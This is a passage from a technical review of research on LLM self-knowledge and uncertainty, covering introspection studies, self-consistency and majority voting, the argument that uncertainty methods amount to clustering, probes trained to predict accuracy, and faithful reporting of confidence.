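Moran and Whiting looked for self-knowledge by comparing models with one another. They tested 20 models from seven developers, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge (SQuAD), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), contract law (LegalBench), competition mathematics (MATH), olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode). On most benchmarks, they withheld helpful material, such as a Wikipedia passage or the answer options, and asked the model whether it could answer correctly without it. The model gave a brief explanation and then answered yes or no. In a second version, they showed the model the material and, if it answered correctly, asked whether it could have done so without the material.

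The ordinary correlation between two models' yes-or-no replies can be low even when both rank the questions by difficulty in the same order. Suppose one model says yes to 80% of the questions and another says yes to 20%, all of which the first also says yes to. They could be using the same ranking with different cut-offs, yet the correlation is only 0.25. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which is 1 in this example. It assumes that each reply depends on whether a hidden graded score passes a cut-off, and estimates the correlation between the hidden scores.

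They then used factor analysis to find how few underlying scales could account for the correlations among all the models. The two largest accounted for these shares of the variation:

| Benchmark | Largest scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% |

Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual tasks the models largely share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their cut-offs. They attribute part of the second scale to models that almost always say yes or almost always say no, which makes the correlations hard to estimate. Their conclusion fits SQuAD and MMLU-Pro reasonably well, but on LegalBench the second scale is almost as large as the first. On mathematics and programming, they found no single dominant scale and the method's assumptions did not hold, so they treat those results as exploratory.

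A shared scale of confidence might be justified, because the models also tend to fail on the same questions. On SQuAD, a single scale accounted for about 68% of the variation in which answers were correct. This scale only partly matched the confidence scale, with a correlation of 0.59 across all questions. When Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed, either in their confidence or in their results, the correlation fell to 0.23. On Omni-MATH it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Removing the extremes lowers almost any correlation, which explains part of the drop. Still, the models were much better at spotting trivial and impossible questions than at ordering the ones in between.

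The most direct test compares two models question by question. When model A says yes and model B says no, is A more likely to be right than B? If $P$ is a model's result on a question and $C$ its confidence, the covariance between the two differences is

$$\operatorname{cov}(P_A - P_B,\; C_A - C_B) = \underbrace{\operatorname{cov}(P_A,C_A) + \operatorname{cov}(P_B,C_B)}_{\text{predicting itself}} - \underbrace{\bigl[\operatorname{cov}(P_A,C_B) + \operatorname{cov}(P_B,C_A)\bigr]}_{\text{predicting the other}}$$

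If each model's confidence predicts the other's results as well as its own, the two parts cancel. Moran and Whiting used a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, built on the same two differences. A perfect score would be 1, and the average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. These averages were slightly higher than chance would produce, but the effect disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy. A model's yes or no described another model's performance about as well as it described that model's own.

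They also asked one typical model per benchmark (two on SQuAD) for its judgment 20 times, with some randomness, and used the share of yeses as its confidence. They compared this with the average judgment of all the models, and with a simple classifier that counted features such as hedging words in the question and in the model's explanation. The AUROCs for predicting the typical model's correctness were:

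| Benchmark and model | Own judgment | Average of all models | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

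The group predicted a model's results better than the model did in every row but one, where they were about equal. The model may still have had private information, because averaging over many models cancels out their individual errors and can therefore beat a single model that has slightly more information but is less consistent. The classifier also had an advantage, because it learned from examples with known results. Even so, its success on LegalBench suggests that the explanations contained useful signs of likely failure that the final yes or no did not reflect.

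### Why mathematics looked different

On MATH, τ was higher, at 0.072, and it persisted among models of equal accuracy. Moran and Whiting read the explanations and found that many of the reasoning models had started solving the problem when asked whether they could solve it. Their confidence reflected how the attempt had gone, so the higher τ is not good evidence of self-knowledge.

The pattern across pairs supports this explanation. The median τ was 0.129 when one model was a reasoning model and the other was not, but pairs of the same type showed no significant effect. Moran and Whiting exclude attempts at the problem by definition, because they are testing whether a model can judge its capabilities without using them. Someone who wants to avoid wrong answers has no reason to exclude them, because an attempt is a good test of whether the model can solve a problem, though it takes more computation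 than a quick judgment.

The study's main limit is that most of its confidence judgments came before the model had answered, and the rest concerned a hypothetical attempt without help. Most of the confidence signals in this report accompany an existing answer, which may provide evidence about its own correctness. The main comparisons also used a single yes or no per question, with randomness turned off, so they could not distinguish a firm yes from a marginal one and could easily have missed small differences between models. The study is good evidence against large amounts of self-knowledge in quick advance judgments, but much weaker evidence about confidence in finished answers.

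### When models predict each other

A different approach is to train models to predict whether answers are correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to predict its own and the other's correctness on MMLU. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions. In another comparison, the two models were about equally good at predicting either one's correctness. Neither result suggests that a model has much special information about itself.

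There can be little to find if the models fail on the same questions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own:

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r$ is 0.8 and $c$ is 0.9, only about 21% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. This 21% is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could explain, since a model may have stable habits that it can't report.

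*Masked by Consensus* (2026) addresses this by looking separately at questions on which models disagree. It trains classifiers to predict whether a model is correct, using either that model's activations or another model's. Over all questions, using the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. On factual questions where the models disagreed, it gave about 5% better predictions for every model tested. Shared difficulty alone can't explain this advantage. Its size depends on how the questions were chosen, though, because if two models never agree, a classifier that detects what one of them knows will be misleading about the other. The result concerns activations, so it is compatible with Moran and Whiting's finding that such information hardly shows up in a model's stated yes or no.

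The strongest evidence that models can use private information comes from a task that doesn't involve judging whether answers are correct. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own output, such as the second character of the text they would write after "Early in 1931, the". Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common outcome. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on new sets of questions.

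Binder and colleagues then trained other models on the same facts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. When they changed a model's behaviour with more training, its predictions about itself changed to match. The models evidently had some information about themselves that other models did not get from the same examples.

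The model's advantage may just be the ability to run itself. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could work out internally what it would write and then read off the second character. This would give it access that others lack, but wouldn't necessarily help it detect a wrong answer, because it may be as confident in a mistaken answer it simulates as in a correct one. The trained models also failed on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and did no better on related tests of self-awareness.

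### The reality check

Singh and colleagues accept that the self-prediction result shows privileged access, meaning access to internal information that the input doesn't reveal, but they deny that it shows the model representing its own states as such. They also repeated other introspection experiments and found that some don't establish even privileged access.

In one experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's own activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Success seemed to require the model to detect its own activations. Singh and colleagues found that, on one kind of label, simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the model or better. For another kind, they scrambled the labels used to define the pattern of activation, so that the pattern no longer followed the meaning of the sentences.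 The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that Claude models could sometimes detect when someone had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues could not test those models, so they used four open ones and added trials in which only the prompt text pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in these trials too. They may have detected something unusual without being able to identify its source.

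These experiments have the same fault as the probes in Seo and colleagues' study, in that what researchers measure inside a model can still be predictable from outside it. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, since the experiments don't show that models lack it. In their survey, Liu and colleagues similarly call findings on whether models know the limits of their knowledge "generally mixed".

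### Acting on confidence

Animals can't report their confidence, so psychologists let them skip a trial when they are unsure. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method to language models released in 2024 and 2025. Its Delegate Game shows a model how well a teammate did on earlier questions. The model then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass along the questions it would get wrong.

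Ackerman controlled for topic, question length and, where available, human ratings of difficulty, in case models were only recognizing hard questions. The analysis also controlled for some models' estimates of the share of college-educated people who would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between whether a model had earlier answered a question correctly and whether it later chose to answer it was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The best model's decisions correlated more strongly with its earlier token probabilities, at nearly 0.5.

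The cues of difficulty often predicted the models' decisions at least as well as these internal signals did, and the models sometimes misused those cues. Several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

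The remaining correlation is evidence of something beyond how hard people find the questions. But some questions can be hard for language models in particular, and Ackerman did not control for other models' results, so some of the 0.3 could reflect difficulty that language models share.

A second game is harder to explain that way. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. To change it deliberately, the model must work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they did so when told only that the answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, though at best about half as much as they should have. Some could have done this by answering more randomly or by choosing an implausible option. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and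 GPT-4o Mini, the tests ruled out these explanations on both sets of questions. Like Binder and colleagues' study, this is evidence that models can predict what they will say, which is different from knowing whether it is right.

### After the answer exists

Kumaran and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model assesses its answer after producing it. They tested whether the information Gemma 3 27B stores just after its answer affects its stated confidence. When they took the activations at that position from a question the model had answered with low confidence and inserted them into one it had answered with high confidence, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

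Intervening at the position just before the answer, where the network chooses the first word, had no effect on stated confidence. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend on a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

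This may help explain why Moran and Whiting found so little, since they mostly asked before there was an answer to evaluate. But Kumaran and colleagues did not check whether another model would have evaluated the same answer in the same way, and they leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense. A teacher marking a pupil's work also evaluates how well an answer fits a question, so a model's ability to do this does not by itself show that it knows itself.

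If a model's confidence differs between two answers to the same question, the question's difficulty can't explain the difference. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, describe a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and always gives a confidence of 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. This confidence is perfectly calibrated and, with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, has an AUROC of 0.95. But it can't help choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same number.

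They therefore measured within-question discrimination. They sampled 30 answers to each question, paired every right answer with every wrong answer to the same question, and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. They tested nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions. They also used confidence to weight the votes when choosing the most common answer, and calculated how many ordinary votes would match ten weighted ones:

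| Confidence signal | Within-question discrimination | ECE after temperature scaling | Ordinary votes that match ten weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 14.4 |
| Token probabilities of the whole response | 59.0% | 0.090 | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 18.6 |

Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. All four signals did better, so the models' confidence reflects more than how hard the question is, but even the best signal was right for fewer than two pairs out of three. The signal with the lowest ECE was the least useful for choosing between answers.

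Taubenfeld and colleagues take this as evidence that models can judge their own answers, but more evidence is needed to show that this ability relies on self-knowledge. Two doctoral students read 90 of the responses without knowing the models' confidence and found signs of poor reasoning, such as missing calculations, in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. If readers can see the same warning signs, another model probably could too. A test that isolates self-knowledge would hold the question fixed and compare the model's ratings of its answers with an equally capable model's ratings of the same answers.

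### Which uses need self-knowledge

Filtering out errors doesn't require self-knowledge. Model C is right on 60% of all its questions, but on 90% of those the outsider labelled easy. Shared difficulty is therefore a good enough signal for researchers in the uncertainty tradition who want a warning of errors. Some research is even interested in difficulty itself. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) examines whether confidence could replace difficulty ratings that normally require answers from many solvers. But a filter that has learned the difficulty of particular topics may fail on new ones, as the question-only classifier did on ParaRel.

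Calibration doesn't require self-knowledge either. If model C answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, it can be perfectly calibrated by giving a confidence of 0.90 on every easy question and 0.30 on every hard one. These numbers depend on C's accuracy, but an engineer can measure that accuracy on a test set and set the numbers to match.

In the metacognition tradition, the evidence needed depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a model's confidence predicts correctness, it is enough for confidence to track which questions are generally hard. The claim that a model knows what it knows requires evidence that its confidence predicts its own results better than an equally capable outsider could. Calling this introspection in Singh and colleagues' sense also requires evidence that the model represents its own states.

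Choosing between models is the practical use of confidence that depends most on self-knowledge. Suppose C and D each get 15 of the 50 hard questions right, with no overlap. A router that always picked the right model would get 30 correct answers. If both models' confidence reflects only the shared label, they have the same confidence on all 50 questions, and the router will average 15 correct answers, the same as either model alone. Shared difficulty is enough for a simpler kind of routing, in which a cheap model handles easy questions and passes hard ones to a model that is better at everything. It can't help when the models are about equally good overall but get different questions right. A developer would then do better to test each model on each type of question than to rely on the models' stated confidence.

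## Is a consistent answer a correct one?

Most methods in the uncertainty tradition assume that a model that keeps giving the same answer is probably right. Developers assume this too when they ask a model a question several times and keep the most common answer, a technique called majority voting.

There is good reason to expect a consistent answer to be correct. Most questions have many wrong answers and only one right one, so a model that is guessing tends to scatter its guesses. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, the majority of 15 independent answers is right 79% of the time. The most common answer can be right even when the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, as long as it gives no single wrong answer as often. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests of base models, the share of samples that gave the most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was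 right.

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose two models each answer "What is the capital of Australia?" 100 times:

| | Model that is usually right | Model that is usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 95 | 5 |
| "Sydney" | 5 | 95 |
| Share of the most common answer | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Chance that the majority of 11 answers is right | over 99.999% | under 0.001% |

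No score based only on the distribution of answers can distinguish these models. Asking the second model repeatedly and taking the majority answer also lowers its chance of being right, from 5% for a single answer to almost zero.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out which questions a vote can settle. If most of a model's answers to a question are right, the vote is almost certain to be right too. If none are, voting can't help. In between, the result depends on whether the wrong answers scatter or coincide. Althoubi measures this by the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical:

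$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is how many of them give answer $a$. If six answers are wrong and five of those agree, $C$ is 20/30, or 0.67.

Althoubi switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing the networks themselves. With reasoning on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons, so disagreement among the answers was less likely to reveal an error. On a set of competition mathematics problems, $C$ rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model. The increase also appeared when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong in both modes. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

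On hard questions, even very consistent answers can be unreliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. They sampled 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, Ding's percentages work out as follows for every 100 results:

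| | Most common answer right | Most common answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, at least 80% agreement | 40 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1, less agreement | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, at least 80% agreement | 40 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, less agreement | 12 | 26 |

GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the mini version but no more accurate, and 48% of its consistent answers were wrong. With the cut point at 80% agreement, consistency had an AUROC of about 0.56 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for the mini version. Some of the agreement may have been unrelated to the content of the options. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, which suggests that the models favoured certain positions.

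The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and a single prompt. The two models were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent (0.89 against 0.82). Both are older models without a reasoning mode, so the 48% figure should not be applied to current ones.

### The argument that uncertainty methods are clustering

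Clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity, without labels that say what the groups are. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that this is all most uncertainty methods do, in a paper for the machine learning conference ICML called *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. Their argument has four premises:

1. Semantic entropy clusters a model's answers by meaning.
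2. Methods that build a network of similar answers also cluster them.
3. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, clusters the model's internal states.
4. Clustering can show how tightly items group together, but not whether a group is correct.

They conclude that these methods cannot distinguish a fact from a confident error.

The premise about semantic entropy is plainly true, since the method scores only the sizes of the groups. The one about networks holds too, though it is less obvious. These methods give each pair of answers a similarity score and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of a matrix built from the scores. One common measure of uncertainty is

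$$U = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k).$$

If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 0, the others are 1, and $U$ is 1. If the answers form two unrelated groups, two eigenvalues are 0 and $U$ is 2, so in effect $U$ counts the groups. The Australian example supports the fourth premise, because swapping "Canberra" and "Sydney" leaves every such score unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also compared which questions the methods marked as most uncertain. They used one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and one set of questions, QASC. The Jaccard similarity of two lists is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The bottom row gives the value to expect if both lists were random:

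| Methods compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and network method | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Network method and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

A similarity of 0.080 means that the two lists had about 15% of their questions in common, compared with 10% by chance. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the choice of method matters a great deal. The low overlap also counts against their claim that the methods are "philosophically identical", because three measures of the same thing should overlap more. Differences between the formulas may explain some of the low overlap. For example, a 95–5 split and a 50–50 split both give $U = 2$, but their semantic entropies are 0.29 bits and 1 bit.

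### Is self-assessment clustering too?

The premise about P(True) is the weakest. Chen and colleagues accept that P(True) doesn't compare answers with one another, but they argue that a model's internal states divide into regions of high and low belief, and that P(True) tests which region an answer falls in. Their evidence is a plot of the model's activations, in which answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters.

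The plot doesn't establish this. A network computes P(True) from its activations, so answers with very different scores must have different activations. A perfect truth detector would also produce two clusters, one for true answers and one for false ones.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, provide a better test. They call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's default answer and that answer is wrong. They then measured how well several signals separate correct answers from these errors and, separately, from errors that varied. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the AUROCs were:

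| Confidence signal | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy could not succeed in the last column, because Tan and colleagues had selected errors where the answers had no spread. P(True) did worse on these errors than on those where the answers varied, but it stayed above chance for every model and both sets of questions, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.75. If it measured only consistency, it should have failed too. The extra information might only reflect which questions are hard, but the spread of answers would still not show that.

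Combining stated confidence with consistency can also predict correctness better than either does alone. In Del and colleagues' mathematics tests with eight samples, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.814 and agreement among the samples had 0.794. Their average had 0.884, a gain that would be unlikely if the two measured the same thing.

Chen and colleagues exclude token-level scores, ensembles of independently trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels from their argument. These methods can still miss confident errors. A model that answers "Sydney" 95% of the time gives that answer a high token probability, and token probabilities did little better than chance at detecting self-consistent errors.

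Using more than one model helps if the models make different mistakes. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer to only 9.6%. This may be why adding a second model improved error detection in Tan and colleagues' tests. Different models' errors are not fully independent, though. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

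Trained classifiers did best on self-consistent errors, but their AUROC still fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They found that a model's activations for one class of false answers largely overlap with those for true answers, so training on labels may not help a classifier much in telling them apart. Activations for another class of false answers form separate clusters that are easier to detect.

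### How common are stable errors?

Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that Farquhar and colleagues proposed it only for confabulations, which are wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that change when someone rewords the prompt or reorders the options from persistent errors, which stay the same. Persistent errors may come from misconceptions or myths in the training data, and a measure of uncertainty is the wrong tool for finding them.

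Chen and colleagues consider a related defence, that uncertainty scores measure what a model believes, not whether its answers are true. They reply that a score is no use as a safeguard if it accurately reflects confidence in a wrong answer. They also point out that researchers already treat these scores as indicators of correctness, because they evaluate them by AUROC against correctness. The defence works for semantic entropy as a detector of confabulations, but not for a product that uses it to filter out errors in general. How many errors such a product misses depends on how common stable errors are.

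How often models are consistently wrong varies a lot between them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three models on questions about financial reports, with eight further samples for each answer tested. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, at 69.9%, but 19% of its answers were unanimous and wrong, which was nearly two thirds of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 60.1% of the time, but only 5% of its answers were unanimous and wrong, or about an eighth of its errors. On a second set of questions, between 4% and 7% of each model's answers were unanimous and wrong.

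Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied across repeated answers became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking for disagreement among answers can therefore reveal a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

Post-training may add to the problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that for 68.4% of confident errors in post-trained models, the model gave the same false answer in repeated samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790 suggests that results aren't always this poor. The kind of question probably matters too, because the confident errors were concentrated on little-known subjects.

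A model can be wrong with high certainty even on a question it otherwise answers correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They then put some text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the wrong answers. They measured certainty by the first token's probability, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

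The 10% to 40% is the share of confident errors among errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, not among all errors. Simhi and colleagues left out false beliefs such as "Sydney". Their result does show that consistency on one version of a prompt doesn't guarantee a right answer on another. The confident errors were also not random. For one Mistral model, the confident errors after the child's request and those after a different introduction had a Jaccard similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.08 for random selections of errors.

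In the published version, Simhi and colleagues add a probe-based method that outperforms existing methods on these errors. This supports Chen and colleagues' recommendation to train on correctness labels, as long as the training teaches a model to detect its errors and not just its uncertainty.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this directly in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. They trained ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Two of these three topics had both four-option and ten-option versions, which made five sets of questions.

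The training and test questions covered different topics. Models trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, were tested on ophthalmology and physiology. The arithmetic topics were much more similar. The models trained on addition, subtraction and harder multiplication, and were tested on multiplication by a one-digit number.

Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They defined output consistency as

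$$1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities in bits and $M$ is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 95% of its probability to one of four options and 5% to another. Its consistency is 0.86 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.95 if the favoured option is correct and at most 0.05 if it isn't.

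Before any training, the researchers asked each model to give the percentage chance that its upcoming answer would be right. These percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. The researchers then added a probe and trained it, along with small adjustments to the network, so that the probe's output would match the model's accuracy. On the test topics, the average correlation rose to 0.73. Some of this gain may come from using a probe instead of stated percentages, rather than from the training.

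On most topics, however, the trained prediction followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical test, its correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The prediction was about right where the model consistently chose the correct option, but far too high where it consistently chose a wrong one. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, the prediction followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

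Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close the test questions were to the training questions, so they tested every trained model on all five sets. The last column shows the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency:

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects or medicine | −0.14 |
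| Academic subjects or medicine | All five sets | −0.13 |

The same pattern held for individual questions. The less a test question resembled the nearest training questions, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency, relative to accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

A probe trained to predict a language model's accuracy can learn to predict its consistency instead, because consistent answers are usually correct. Suppose the language model gives 95% of its probability to one option on each of ten questions, and that option is correct on eight of them. Its accuracy is 0.95 on those eight and, if the other 5% goes to the correct option, 0.05 on the other two. If the probe can't tell which two are wrong, it minimizes its squared error by predicting the average, 0.77, for all ten. The probe can reduce its error on every topic by learning that concentrated answers are usually right, but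 it needs more specific information to learn which ones are wrong.

The order in which the models learned fits this explanation. On the academic and medical questions, predictions followed consistency early in training. Later they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test topics. The probe sat at the end of the network, where the model computes its answer probabilities, so Yax and colleagues also checked whether it was just reading those probabilities. When they moved it to the middle, the average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. Predictions still followed consistency on the academic and medical questions. On arithmetic, they had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, but that difference almost disappeared.

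They describe a model basing its confidence on the consistency of its answers as a first-person form of metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own state. Learning how well it does on familiar topics is a third-person form, since an outsider could learn the same thing from examples. To justify the "first-person" label, they would need the kind of comparison with other models described in the previous section.

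The gap between the two correlations is also modest. Consistency and accuracy usually rise together in a competent model, and a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar medical topics is useful. Consistency is least reliable as a guide when the model is confidently wrong. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may have no internal signal that identifies these errors, because its false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones.

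Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on self-consistent errors, although it had been trained on a different set of questions. It had two advantages over the predictors in Yax and colleagues' study. It examined the model after the answer was written, and all the errors in its training data were self-consistent, so it could not succeed by treating consistent answers as correct. Treating consistent answers as wrong can't explain most of its success either. That rule helps slightly, because correct answers sometimes varied and these errors never did, but applying it by reversing semantic entropy gives an average AUROC of only about 0.54. Developers who want to catch confident errors may therefore need to train probes on them specifically. Both studies used small models, and it is not yet known whether the same is true of the largest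 ones.

### Reporting uncertainty faithfully

Yona and colleagues doubt that models can separate all their right answers from their wrong ones, and eliminating errors by refusing to answer would also withhold many correct answers. They propose the more modest goal of having models report their internal uncertainty faithfully, so that a wrong answer comes with a suitable warning whenever the model is unsure of it.

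Their measure compares two numbers. A model's internal confidence in an answer is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it. The decisiveness of a reply is the probability that a reader would give to the answer being true, judging only by the wording. For a reply with one claim,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{internal confidence}|.$$

If the model that usually answers "Sydney" sounds 95% sure of that answer, its faithfulness is 1. When it happens to answer "Canberra", its internal confidence is only 0.05, so a faithful reply would express strong doubt about the right answer.

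Yona and colleagues argue that this goal is achievable in principle because it depends only on what happens inside the model. If the model's confidence is 0.6, it has to detect that and choose words to match, whether or not the answer is true. Current models still do this poorly. They typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on an averaged version of the measure, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to internal confidence.

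A faithful report shows a user whether the model would probably give the same answer again, without the user having to ask repeatedly, and an expression of doubt is a good reason to check. A software agent can also use the report to decide when to look something up, which is one of the uses Yona and colleagues have in mind. But an agent that is sure of a wrong answer, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, won't look it up.

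A report of confidence based on consistency is less useful as reassurance. If GPT-4.1 had expressed confidence on GPQA whenever at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, its confident answers would have been right 52% of the time and its doubtful ones about 35%. For the mini version with step-by-step reasoning, the rates would have been 72% and about 38%, according to Ding's figures. Users of both models would read "I am confident", but GPT-4.1's confident answers would be wrong much more often.

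A model is faithful when its decisiveness matches its internal confidence. Decisiveness measures whether a reader thinks the answer is true, while internal confidence measures whether the model would repeat it. A perfectly faithful model therefore leads readers to believe an answer to the extent that the model would repeat it, which is appropriate only if its consistency matches its accuracy.

Yona and colleagues compare a faithful model to a doctor whom patients trust because the doctor distinguishes firm diagnoses from hypotheses. Patients can rely on that distinction because a good doctor's firm diagnoses are usually right. To rely on a model the same way, users need to know how often its consistent answers have been right on questions like theirs, and they can't learn this from a faithful report.

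## Do graders and error counts distort measured discrimination?

An AUROC describes a model accurately only if the correctness labels are sound and the model made enough errors. On open-ended questions, the labels usually come from automated graders, which make mistakes. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% relied on automated graders. The most common were another language model acting as judge and formulas that count shared words. Of the papers that used an automated grader, only 23% had checked it against human judgments.

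### When grading errors are random

Suppose a grader gives the wrong label with probability $p$, whatever the answer. AUROC compares an answer marked right with one marked wrong. With probability $(1-p)^2$ both labels are correct, and the pair counts towards the true AUROC, $a$. With probability $p^2$ both are mistaken, and the pair counts towards $1-a$. Otherwise both answers are really right or both are really wrong, so the comparison is a coin toss. Ielanskyi and colleagues add these up to get

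$$\text{measured AUROC} = a(1-2p) + p.$$

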